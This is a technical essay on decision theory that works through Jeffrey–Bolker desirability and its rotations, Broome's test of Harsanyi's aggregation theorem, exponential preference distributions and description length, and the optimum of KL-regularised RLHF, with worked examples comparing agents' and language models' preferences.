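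In Jeffrey's theory, the agent doesn't have to rank gambles that she thinks could never happen. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory she has to compare lotteries with any probabilities, and in Savage's she has to compare every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Broome points out that this includes a gamble in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that leads to drinking lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* argues for Jeffrey's theory because it doesn't require such comparisons and because it lets the agent have beliefs about her own choices.

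This treatment of choices has a well-known difficulty. Suppose a woman and her twin each decide whether to be nice or nasty. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and the other gets nothing. The twins think alike, so the woman is 90% sure that her twin will do whatever she does. Jeffrey's formula then gives 4.5 for being nice and 1.6 for being nasty. But her choice has no effect on her twin's, and whatever her twin does, she gets more by being nasty. Broome accepts that this may count against the formula as a guide to decisions, but defends it as a measure of value. It would be better for the woman if she turned out to be nice, and she would be pleased to learn that she will be. This sense of value is the one that matters for comparing two agents' goals.

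### Averaging and impartiality

Bolker's axioms require preferences over all events except the impossible one to be complete, transitive and continuous. They also include two conditions specific to this theory.

The averaging axiom says that if A and B can't both happen and the agent prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she must find "A or B" equally good. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty Museum. Learning only that she will visit one of the two should please her less than learning that it will be the Jurassic, and more than learning that it will be the Getty. As Broome notes, averaging is much weaker than independence, which covers mixtures in any proportion rather than only the proportions set by the agent's own beliefs.

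The impartiality axiom lets us work out from an agent's preferences whether she thinks two events equally likely. Suppose A and B have utility 0 and C has utility 1, and she gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. C would have a probability of 0.5 if she learned that A or C is true, but only 0.25 if she learned that B or C is true. She therefore prefers "A or C" to "B or C", which shows that she thinks A less likely than B. Indifference would show that she thinks them equally likely. Impartiality requires this test for equal likelihood to give the same answer for any third event that excludes A and B and is better or worse than they are.

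Jeffrey admitted that the impartiality axiom "is there because we need it". Broome finds it unsatisfactory that explaining the axiom relies on expected utility, which the axioms are supposed to establish, but adds that one of Savage's axioms has the same fault. Bolker (1998), in slides for a symposium on *The Logic of Decision*, compared impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". If Bolker is right, the theory is closer to von Neumann and Morgenstern's than it first appears.

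Bolker proved the main theorem in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and interpreted it in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there are a probability measure P and a signed measure Q such that

A ≿ B exactly when Q(A)/P(A) ≥ Q(B)/P(B).

A signed measure adds up over mutually exclusive events, as a probability measure does, but it can be negative. The ratio Q(A)/P(A) is the desirability of A, so Q(A) is desirability multiplied by probability. If A and B exclude each other, the desirability of "A or B" is

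(Q(A) + Q(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)),

which is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities.

Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* explains that averaging and continuity alone guarantee a function J(x, A) that adds up over mutually exclusive events for each number x, increases with x, and equals zero exactly when x is the desirability of A. Impartiality holds if and only if J can have the form x·P(A) − Q(A), which makes the desirability of A equal to Q(A)/P(A). Without impartiality, events still have desirabilities, but we may not be able to separate these into a probability and a value.

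### Making both measures probabilities

If there are finitely many outcomes, we can turn Q into a probability measure as well. We first add a constant to the utilities so that none is negative, and then divide them by their average under P. Now let

q(x) = p(x)·u(x),

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x. These numbers sum to 1, and the desirability of an event is Q(event)/P(event). Some writers call Q "shouldness". The pair P and Q contains all the agent's preferences over events, so we no longer need a separate utility function.

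Suppose agent 1 thinks A, B and C are equally likely. Its utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 average 0.5, so dividing by the average gives 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying these by the probability of each outcome, 1/3, gives Q = (2/3, 1/3, 0).

| Event | P | Q | Q/P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| C | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | 2/3 | 1 | 3/2 |
| A or C | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| B or C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

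Q(event) is the share of the agent's total expected utility that comes from that event. The event is good news if the ratio is above 1 and bad news if it is below 1. When the agent learns something, we can update both measures by the ordinary rule for conditional probability, and their ratio still ranks the events that remain possible.

Q depends on the probabilities an agent gives to outcomes as well as on what it wants. If agent 1 instead gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, Q would become (0.2, 0.8, 0), with most of the weight on B, although A would still be the agent's favourite. Two agents can even have the same Q and opposite preferences. If Q is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for both, an agent with P = (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) has utilities of 2, 1 and 2/3, so it ranks A first and C last. An agent with P = (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) has the reverse ranking.

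### Moving content between probability and utility

We can draw each event as an arrow from the origin to the point (P(event), Q(event)). If two events exclude each other, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. The slope of an arrow is the event's desirability, so the agent prefers events with steeper arrows. The picture makes the averaging axiom easy to see, because the sum of two arrows points in a direction between them.

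Only the order of the arrows' directions matters for preference. We can stretch, shear or rotate the whole picture without changing this order, as long as we don't reflect it and every arrow still points to the right. In symbols, the new measures are

P′ = cQ + dP and Q′ = aQ + bP,

where ad − bc > 0 and P′ is positive for every possible event. We also choose c and d so that the total probability is 1. Bolker's uniqueness theorem, as Broome states it, says that these are exactly the pairs that represent the same preferences. The new desirability is U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d), and for any events A and B,

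U′(A) − U′(B) = (ad − bc)·(U(A) − U(B)) / [(cU(A) + d)·(cU(B) + d)].

Each factor in the denominator is P′/P for one of the events, so the denominator is positive. The ranking therefore stays the same if the determinant ad − bc is positive and reverses if it is negative. If c = 0, the probabilities do not change and the transformation is an ordinary affine transformation of utility. If c is not 0, the probabilities change too, and the transformation is called a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, though it need not be a rotation in the strict geometrical sense.

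When P and Q are both probability measures, we can get a new pair by mixing them:

P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q and Q′ = βP + (1 − β)Q.

The determinant is α − β, so the ranking stays the same exactly when α > β, provided P′ remains positive. This condition is easy to apply to the wrong formula. If P′ = αP + (1 − β)Q and Q′ = βQ + (1 − α)P, the determinant is α + β − 1, and the condition becomes α + β > 1. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, for example, this second mixture reverses every strict preference even though α > β.

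Setting α = 1/2 and β = 0 in the first formula for agent 1 leaves Q at (2/3, 1/3, 0) and changes P to (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The ratios for A, B and C become 4/3, 1 and 0, which rescale to 1, 3/4 and 0. The utility of B has risen from 1/2 to 3/4, but the ranking of events is the same. *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) gives this example with the outcomes in the opposite order. In the paper, each outcome can come about in many ways that make no difference to the agent, so the two pairs of measures give the same ranking of far more events than the six in the table.

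For example, agent 1 finds B as good as "A or C". If it thinks A and C equally likely, B is as good as an even chance of A. If it thinks A three times as likely as C, B is as good as a 3/4 chance of A. The ranking of events doesn't determine which is true. Samet and Schmeidler describe this as a trade-off in which more optimistic probabilities go with smaller gains in utility at the top of the scale. A standard gamble with stated probabilities would distinguish the two cases, but Jeffrey's agent doesn't have to rank such gambles.

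The two probability measures can even disagree about which of two events is more likely. Suppose a coin toss is independent of the outcomes. Under agent 1's original probabilities, C has probability 1/3 and "A and the coin lands heads" has probability 1/6. Under the new ones, C has probability 1/6 and "A and the coin lands heads" has probability 1/4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* explain that such disagreements are unavoidable, because two probability measures that rank all the events in Bolker's setting the same way must be identical.

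### The left path and the right path

The rotation can change an agent's apparent beliefs in strange ways. Suppose a traveller reaches a fork in the road. She may be in Left World, where the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. Or she may be in Right World, where the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. She thinks the two worlds are equally likely and gives each path a probability of one half in both worlds. The table shows what happens if we rotate her arrows anticlockwise by 30 degrees and then rescale them so the probabilities sum to 1.

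| | Probability | Utility | Probability after rotation | Utility after rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left path in Left World (golden city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path in Left World (badlands) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path in Right World (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path in Right World (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

At first, the left path has a desirability of 0.25 and the right path −0.25. After the rotation, these become 0.97 and 0.29, so she still goes left. But she now appears to treat her choice of path as evidence about which world she is in. The probability of Left World is 0.25 if she takes the left path and 0.69 if she takes the right path. The golden city also appears much less likely and much more valuable than before.

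The example depends on the traveller having probabilities for her own choices. *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that Isaac Levi thinks such probabilities make no sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz think they make sense and are often needed in deliberation.

### Whether the rotation tells us anything

One objection is that the rotation is only a mathematical device. Any number is the ratio of many pairs of numbers, and calling the denominator a probability doesn't make it a belief. We can also ask whether beliefs are consistent and fit the evidence, without mentioning what anybody wants. On this view, P is more fundamental, and a rotated pair describes the same behaviour in a confusing way.

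One reply is that the freedom to rotate comes from the preferences themselves. Savage's axioms rule it out, but only by making the agent rank acts she may think impossible. If she can only compare events given what she now believes, her preferences don't determine which part is belief and which is desire. Asset prices mix the two in a similar way. Suppose a boom and a recession are equally likely, but people need money more in a recession. They might pay 60p for a promise of £1 in a recession and 40p for a promise of £1 in a boom. Traders who use 0.6 and 0.4 as probabilities can price other assets correctly, although nobody believes that a recession has a 60% chance.

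This reply is convincing if rankings of events are all we have. But the same example also supports the objection, since we could recover the even odds from how often recessions happen. Several theorists have added information of this sort to Jeffrey's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Joyce adds conditions on the agent's judgements of which events are more likely, and Richard Bradley adds preferences about conditional statements. Samet and Schmeidler consider how the agent would rank events if she had chosen other acts, and require these rankings to fit together. Each addition gives a unique probability measure and a utility function unique up to an affine transformation.

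P is also unique without such additions if some events are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad. P must remain positive after any transformation, so cU + d must be positive for every event, and when utilities are unbounded in both directions this is possible only if c = 0. With finitely many outcomes, utilities are bounded, so some rotation is always possible.

### Adding up several people's preferences

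Broome used Jeffrey's theory to test Harsanyi's theorem that a group's utility function must be a sum of its members' utility functions if everyone is rational and the group respects unanimous preferences. He assumed that each person's preferences and the social preferences all satisfy Bolker's axioms. He also assumed that the social preferences rank two events equally if everybody is indifferent between them, and rank one event higher if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

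He first adjusts each person's utilities so that Q is zero for the event that is certain to happen. Good news then has a positive Q and bad news a negative one. If, for each person, some event is good or bad news for them and neutral for everybody else, the social Q must be a weighted sum of the individual Qs, with positive weights. Utility is Q divided by P, so adding the Qs amounts to adding utilities only if the individual and social probabilities are the same or rotations can make them the same.

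One of Broome's counterexamples shows that this can fail even when the individuals agree about probabilities. Suppose Ann and Ben think four cases are equally likely. Ann's utility is 1 in cases 3 and 4 and −1 in cases 1 and 2, while Ben's is 1 in cases 2 and 3 and −1 in cases 1 and 4. The social Q is the average of their Qs, but the social probabilities of cases 1 to 4 are 1/4, 1/8, 1/4 and 3/8.

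| News | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Social utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1 or 2 | −1 | 0 | −2/3 |
| Case 1 or 4 | 0 | −1 | −2/5 |
| Case 3 or 4 | 1 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Case 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

These social preferences treat a loss to Ann as worse than an equal loss to Ben, but a gain to Ben as better than an equal gain to Ann. No fixed weights on Ann's and Ben's utilities could produce both rankings. Broome proves that the social preferences nevertheless respect unanimity, and that no rotation can turn the social utility function into a sum of Ann's and Ben's utility functions.

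He can rescue Harsanyi's theorem with two strong assumptions, neither of which is enough alone. The first is that for anything that could matter to one person, however good or bad, there is something that matters exactly as much to that person and not at all to anyone else. He thinks this is implausible. A nuclear war is near the bottom of most people's rankings, and it is hard to imagine anything just as bad for one person that wouldn't matter to anyone else. The second is that everyone's utilities are unbounded above and below, which prevents rotations.

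Broome had expected the extra freedom in choosing utility functions to make it easier to find ones that add up, but he found that it made this harder. He suspects that Harsanyi's theorem works in other theories partly because they require people to rank causally impossible gambles, and he advises caution about the theorem. His result also raises a difficulty for combining agents with different beliefs, because a group's probabilities and utilities may not be obtainable by combining its members' probabilities and utilities separately.

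### Distances between the three agents

Suppose the three agents all think A, B and C are equally likely, and we know this, so the rotation is no longer a problem. Q is then proportional to utility, so each agent's favourite outcome gets the most weight, which was not true of the target distributions. But Q still depends on where we put the zero of utility. The next table shows Q with each agent's worst outcome at 0, and then after adding 1 to all the utilities.

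| | Worst outcome at 0 (A, B, C) | Worst outcome at 1 (A, B, C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.44, 0.33, 0.22 |
| Agent 2 | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 0.44, 0.22, 0.33 |
| Agent 3 | 0.47, 0.53, 0 | 0.39, 0.41, 0.20 |

Adding 1 to both utility functions reduces the total variation distance between agents 1 and 2 from 1/3 to 1/9, although neither agent's preferences have changed. The KL divergence between them falls from infinity to 0.045. Adding a large enough constant would bring the two distributions as close as we like.

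The choice of zero can also determine which agent is closer to agent 1. When each agent's worst outcome has utility 0, agent 3 is closer, at a distance of 0.19. Adding 1 to the utilities of agents 1 and 2, but not to agent 3's, leaves all three agents' preferences unchanged but makes agent 2 closer, at a distance of 1/9 compared with 2/9 for agent 3.

If we set the utility of every agent's worst outcome to 0, the distance between agents depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose we add an outcome D, and agents 1 and 2 each find the worst of A, B and C only as good as an even chance of A or D. If the agents think all four outcomes equally likely and D has utility 0, their distributions over A, B and C are the ones in the right-hand column, and D gets no weight. Adding an outcome they both dislike has reduced the distance between them to 1/9. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities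 by a positive number doesn't change the distance, because the number cancels when we normalise. If we exponentiated the utilities before normalising, an added constant would cancel instead, but the distributions would depend on the size of the unit.

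## Turning utilities into probabilities with an exponential

If we exponentiate an agent's utilities and then normalise them, we get the preference distribution

P(x) = exp(αu(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(αu(y)).

The sum runs over all outcomes y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The positive number α is called the inverse temperature because physicists use the same formula for the probability that a body at a given temperature is in a state with a given energy. They call P a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. Machine-learning researchers call the formula a softmax and often use it to model noisy choices, but here P describes only what an agent wants.

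Unlike Jeffrey's Q, P does not change when we move the zero of utility. Adding a constant c to every utility multiplies every exponential, and therefore Z, by exp(αc), so the factor cancels. An exponential is the only increasing function that works, because the ratio between two outcomes' weights must stay the same when both utilities rise by the same amount. P also leaves out the agent's beliefs, which Q mixed with the agent's desires.

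With α = 1, the three agents have these distributions:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Agent 2 | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 |
| Agent 3 | 0.398 | 0.440 | 0.162 |

Each agent's favourite outcome gets the most probability. Even its worst outcome gets some, so the KL divergence between any two of the agents' distributions is finite.

Taking logarithms gives ln P(x) = αu(x) − ln Z. This is an affine transformation of u, so an agent's log probabilities are also a utility function for it. Agent 1's are −0.68, −1.18 and −1.68. These are equally spaced, so B is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C, and we can tell this from P without knowing α. But each value of α gives a different distribution for the same preferences. For example, squaring agent 1's probabilities and renormalising gives its distribution for α = 2.

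### Ortega and Braun's theorem

The logarithm also follows from an argument about rewards. Ortega and Braun, in *A conversion between utility and information*, consider a reward function r that says how desirable an event is, given that some other event has happened. They require its values to be real numbers that add up over joint events, so that

r(x and y) = r(x) + r(y given x).

In their example, the reward of drinking coffee and eating a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given the coffee. They also require one event to have a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable. They prove that the reward r of an event must then be k ln Pr, where Pr is the event's probability and k is a positive number that sets the unit.

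The proof compares long runs of events. More probable events have higher rewards, so an event's reward is some increasing function g of its probability. Suppose ten events happen in a row, each with probability 0.2 given the ones before. Their joint probability is 0.2¹⁰ and their rewards add up, so g(0.2¹⁰) = 10·g(0.2). In the same way, 23 heads in a row have a reward of 23·g(0.5). The run of ten events is less likely than 23 heads but more likely than 24, so 10·g(0.2) lies between 23·g(0.5) and 24·g(0.5), and g(0.2) is between 2.3 and 2.4 times g(0.5). The ratio of the logarithms, ln 0.2 / ln 0.5, lies between the same limits for the same reason. Longer runs bring the limits as close together as we like, so the two ratios must be equal. The same holds for any two probabilities, so g is a multiple of the logarithm.

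The theorem shows how probability and desirability must be related if one always rises with the other, but the requirement about order assumes that it does. Ortega and Braun justify this assumption by saying that some histories may be more probable than others because the system finds them more desirable. This is reasonable for a thermostat, which we can describe as wanting the temperatures it usually produces. It is much less reasonable for events an agent does not control. A sailor may meet more storms than calm days without wanting storms. One of their examples treats a coin that lands heads 90% of the time as an agent with an expected utility, though few people would say the coin wants to land heads.

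Another result in the paper avoids this problem by starting from desirabilities. For any desirabilities d(x) assigned to finitely many outcomes, and any positive α, there is a probability distribution whose log probabilities are αd(x) plus a constant. This is the distribution P defined above, and using it doesn't require believing that desirable outcomes are likely. But because the result holds for every positive α, it gives no reason to choose a particular value.

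Log probabilities measure desirability only for single outcomes. For agent 1, "A or C" has a log probability of −0.37 when α = 1, higher than the −0.68 of A alone, even though C is the agent's worst outcome. Adding outcomes to an event can only make it more probable, so the certain event has the highest log probability, zero. Treating log probabilities as the desirability of events therefore contradicts Jeffrey's averaging axiom, under which "A or C" must rank between A and C. Averaging is surely right if an event's desirability means how welcome the news of it would be.

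*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) later applied very similar conditions to the cost of bringing an event about. It makes more sense here to assume that less probable events cost more. In the paper's example, a gas molecule moves freely around a box at a constant temperature. Pushing it into one quarter of the box with a piston takes twice as much work as pushing it into one half, just as −log(1/4) is twice −log(1/2).

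In this version, an agent starts with a distribution over actions that describes what it would do without deliberating. Multiplying each probability by exp(αu), where u is the action's utility, and then normalising gives the distribution after deliberation. An antelope fleeing a predator has no time to compare every direction, so it stays close to its initial distribution and has a small α. An agent with a large α nearly always finds the best action. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) describes α as the conversion factor between units of information and units of utility. Under this interpretation, α reflects how well the agent can deliberate. With more time, the antelope would have a larger α but the same preferences.

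### Shorter descriptions

The exponential form also connects expected utility with message length. Morse code uses one symbol for the common letter "e" and four for the rarer "q", which shortens the average message. The best code for a distribution P uses about −log₂ P(x) bits for outcome x. For agent 1 with α = 1, these lengths are 0.98 bits for A, 1.70 for B and 2.42 for C, so the outcomes it prefers have shorter codes.

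According to *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021), maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the world under a fixed model. For example, under a model in which a house probably stands on a site, a pile of timber takes many bits to describe and a finished house takes few. A builder shortens the description by building the house, while the code used to describe the site stays the same.

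To see why this works in general, suppose that an agent's action leads to a lottery L. The cross-entropy when outcomes come from L and we measure surprise by P is

−Σ L(x) ln P(x) = ln Z − α·EU(L).

Neither Z nor α depends on the action, so the lottery with the lowest cross-entropy has the highest expected utility. The cross-entropy also equals the entropy of L plus the KL divergence KL(L‖P), which averages over outcomes drawn from L. In a review of the post, Leon Lang points out that it reverses the two distributions in the divergence.

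Agent 1 is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. The two options have the same cross-entropy with the agent's preference distribution, but it splits differently into entropy and KL divergence for each option.

| | Entropy | KL divergence to P | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B for certain | 0 | 1.180 | 1.180 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 0.693 | 0.487 | 1.180 |

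An agent that minimised the KL divergence alone would therefore choose the coin toss, and would not be an expected-utility maximiser.

johnswentworth shows that we can nevertheless describe any expected-utility maximiser as minimising a KL divergence, by adding detail to the outcomes until every option has the same entropy. In his example, an agent can let either a coin or a die determine some result. We change the model so that the coin toss and the die roll both always happen, and we include both in the description of the outcome. The agent now chooses only which of them determines the result. There are twelve equally likely combinations of coin and die whatever it chooses, so the entropy is always ln 12.

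For agent 1, we add a coin toss to the option of getting B for certain. That option now leads to "B and heads" or "B and tails", each with probability 1/2. The other option leads to "A and heads" or "C and tails". Both options have an entropy of 0.693. Agent 1 doesn't care how the coin lands, so the new preference distribution splits each outcome's probability equally between heads and tails. The KL divergence is then 1.180 for both options, which matches the agent's indifference between them.

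The construction is correct, but it changes what counts as an outcome. We minimise the divergence to a distribution over outcomes and coin tosses, and agent 1's original distribution over A, B and C would still give the wrong choices if we used it the same way.

### Utilities without an upper limit

Daniel Kokotajlo raised a different objection in the comments on the post. Some utility functions have no maximum. For example, someone who wants as many paperclips as possible can always imagine a world with more. But no description can be shorter than zero bits, so it seems an agent that minimises description length must have a best possible world.

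johnswentworth replied that very bad outcomes cause no difficulty, since their probabilities just approach zero, and that very good ones cause none if there are finitely many outcomes. For an infinite set, he starts with a limit on the number of paperclips and then raises it. Suppose each paperclip adds 1 to utility and α = ln 2, so that each extra paperclip doubles the probability and saves one bit. If at most 9 paperclips are possible, a world with 9 takes about 1 bit to describe and a world with 8 takes about 2. If at most 99 are possible, the same worlds take about 91 and 92 bits. Both numbers grow without limit as we allow more paperclips, but the difference between them is always one bit. We can therefore drop the part that grows and keep only the differences.

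This is enough to rank lotteries whenever their expected utilities are finite, but it doesn't give us a probability distribution. The probability of exactly 9 paperclips is about one half with the lower limit and less than one in 10²⁷ with the higher one, and it goes to zero as the limit rises. We are left with weights whose sum is infinite, which statisticians call an improper distribution. It has no entropy, and we can't calculate its total variation distance from another agent's distribution. So the reply works as a defence of the equivalence for one agent, but it doesn't help us compare two agents.

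### Choosing α

Even with finitely many outcomes, a comparison between two agents depends on α. The next table compares agent 1 with agents 2 and 3, using the same α for all three. Each KL divergence is an expectation over outcomes drawn from agent 1's distribution.

| α | KL divergence, agent 2 | KL divergence, agent 3 | Total variation, agent 2 | Total variation, agent 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
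| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.072 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.121 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.155 | 0.151 | 0.155 | 0.267 |
| 8 | 0.071 | 1.07 | 0.018 | 0.672 |

By KL divergence, agent 3 is closer to agent 1 when α is 1, but agent 2 is much closer when α is 8, even though no agent's preferences have changed. The order switches when α is just above 2. For total variation distance, it switches at about 0.8, so the two measures order agents 2 and 3 differently at α = 1.

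When α is large, almost all of an agent's probability is on its favourite outcome. At α = 8, agents 1 and 2 both put 98% on A, so their disagreement about B and C hardly matters. Agent 3 puts 69% on B, although it only slightly prefers B to A. When α is small, all three distributions are nearly uniform, and the small differences between them reflect the agents' utilities for every outcome. The dislike of C that agents 1 and 3 share then makes their distributions more similar.

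Multiplying an agent's utilities by 8 has the same effect on its distribution as multiplying α by 8, so choosing α amounts to choosing a unit of utility. The agents' preferences give us no reason to choose the same unit for each of them. If we use α = 1 for agent 1 and α = 8 for a second agent with identical preferences, the KL divergence from the first to the second is 1.72, far more than between any two agents in the table.

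If we scale every agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and use the same α, as the table does, the distributions depend on which outcomes are on the list, as Q did. Adding an outcome worse than C would bring agent 1's utilities for A, B and C closer together, which has the same effect on their relative probabilities as lowering α.

The same freedom weakens a claim that johnswentworth makes for his approach. The commenter localdeity imagined someone who likes three quarters of all the states of a world that takes 100 bits to describe. Satisfying this person shortens the description only to 99.58 bits, however much they care. johnswentworth replied that this is an advantage, because the size of a change in utility has no meaning on its own, while the number of bits shows that the person's wishes are easy to satisfy and place little burden on other people.

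The figure of 99.58 bits assumes that the states the person dislikes have zero probability. If those states instead have a utility of 0 and the others have a utility of 1, moving from a disliked state to one of the others saves 1.4 bits when α = 1 and 14.4 bits when α = 10. As the post says, every positive α gives a valid model of the same preferences. The target's share of all possible states has a meaning without α, but only if we know how to count states.

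### Dividing up the outcomes

Suppose A can happen in two ways that all three agents find equally good. For example, if A is going to Cardiff, the train might leave from either of two platforms. If we count these as separate outcomes, A has two terms in the sum instead of one. With α = 1, A's total probability for agent 1 then rises from 0.51 to 0.67, and the probabilities of B and C fall, even though the agent's preferences haven't changed.

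Dividing an outcome into several versions also changes the distances between agents. At α = 1, agent 3 is closer than agent 2 to agent 1 by KL divergence if we treat A as one outcome or two. If we divide A into ten equally good versions, agent 2 is slightly closer, with a divergence of 0.0109 compared with 0.0113 for agent 3.

We can prevent this by stating a reference distribution, which gives each outcome a starting probability for utility to reweight:

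P(x) = ref(x)·exp(αu(x)) / Z.

Z is now the sum of ref(y)·exp(αu(y)). A uniform reference distribution gives the original rule. If the reference distribution gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each, and we then divide A in two, each version of A gets a reference probability of 1/6. The total probability of A stays at 0.51, however many versions we divide it into.

A reference distribution can also make P exist when utility has no maximum. For example, if each extra paperclip adds 1 to utility and halves the reference probability, the weights have a finite sum whenever α is less than ln 2 (about 0.69).

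But we can no longer infer an agent's utilities from P alone, just as we could not from Jeffrey's Q. To recover them, we have to divide P by the reference distribution before taking logarithms.

Merging outcomes that are not equally good remains a problem. Suppose B has two versions with utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for agent 1, and the reference distribution makes them equally likely. An expected-utility maximiser finds this as good as a sure outcome with utility 0.5. But to keep the total probability of B the same when we merge the versions, we have to give B a utility of 0.58 if α = 1 and 0.81 if α = 8. The exponential gives extra weight to the better version, as though the agent had some control over which one happens. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) interprets this number as a certainty equivalent for an agent that will make a further choice that takes some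 effort. This interpretation fits only if the agent can choose between the versions.

### Language models with a reference distribution

We usually have no obvious reference distribution for a person's preferences, but developers do have one when they train a language model to produce responses that people prefer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which responses people will prefer, then adjust the language model to earn more reward. They also penalise it for moving too far from a fixed reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most implementations use a KL divergence for this penalty.

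For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives response y, and let r(y) be the reward. Training aims to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π‖ref),

where KL(π‖ref) is the KL divergence with responses drawn from π, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. We can find the best π without calculus. Let

P\*(y) = ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β·ln(P\*(y)/ref(y)) + β·ln Z. If we put this into the formula for J, the terms containing the reference model cancel, which leaves

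J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖P\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = P\*, so P\* is the unique optimum. P\* is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), so 1/β has the same role as α.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this result from the same fact about KL divergence and notes that researchers in several fields found it independently. The only condition is that Z is finite, which is true if rewards have an upper limit. With finitely many responses and a uniform reference distribution, the penalty becomes a bonus for entropy, and the optimum is the P from the beginning of this section.

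Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimum is (0.35, 0.27, 0.37). Halving β changes it to (0.09, 0.19, 0.71). If the third response can be worded in ten equally good ways, the reference model divides the 0.1 among them, so their total share at the optimum stays the same. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the general rule that responses with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model. A uniform reference distribution would work poorly here because most strings of words are nonsense, and together they would get most of the probability unless α were enormous.

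*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the optimum as an update on evidence. The reference model is the prior, and exp(r/β) serves as the likelihood, so a high reward counts as evidence for a response. The math is the same as for updating a belief, but the result describes what the model should write, not necessarily what anyone believes.

Actual models only approximate P\*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that many training algorithms replace the objective above with something easier to compute. Lambert reports that many developers left out the penalty altogether when training models to reason through problems, because training runs became longer and the rewards, such as whether an answer is correct, became harder to exploit.

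*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective then does not refer to the original model. If correct answers earn 1 and all others earn 0, any distribution that gives all its probability to correct answers is optimal. A model that always gives the same correct proof would do as well as one that gives a hundred different correct proofs, so we could not learn anything about their rewards from the difference between their distributions.

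### What two trained models reveal about their rewards

If developers do use the penalty and training reaches the optimum, we can recover the rewards from the models. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the formula for two responses y and z to the same prompt:

r(y) − r(z) = β·[ln(P\*(y)/ref(y)) − ln(P\*(z)/ref(z))].

In the example with three responses and β = 1, the logarithms of P\*/ref are −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32. They rise in steps of 1, as the rewards do. The formula gives only the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, because adding 5 to the reward of every response to that prompt doesn't change the optimum. So we can't tell whether the developers rewarded responses to one prompt more generously than responses to another.

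Now suppose two developers start from the same reference model and use the same β, but different rewards. The reference model cancels when we divide one optimum by the other, so

ln(P₁(y)/P₂(y)) = (r₁(y) − r₂(y))/β + a constant for the prompt.

We can tell from the two models alone which responses the first developer's rewards favour more than the second's, and by how much in units of β. Even if we don't know β, we can compare the sizes of these disagreements within a prompt, and across prompts if β was the same for all of them.

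Models trained on identical rewards can differ if their developers used different values of β. In the example, where the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the KL divergence from the optimum for β = 1 to the optimum for β = 0.5 is 0.33. Doubling both the rewards and β leaves the optimum unchanged. The reference distribution removes the problem of how to divide outcomes, but the unit of reward is as arbitrary as the unit of utility was.

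Researchers have also compared models that did not start from the same reference. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, point out that we can treat almost any language model as a reweighted version of any other and calculate the rewards that would turn one into the other. They compared Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 this way, asking each for the greatest thing ever in one word. The raw logarithms of the probability ratios were misleading, because two models can give very different tiny probabilities to a word that neither would ever use. They therefore multiplied each logarithm by the average of the two models' probabilities for that word.

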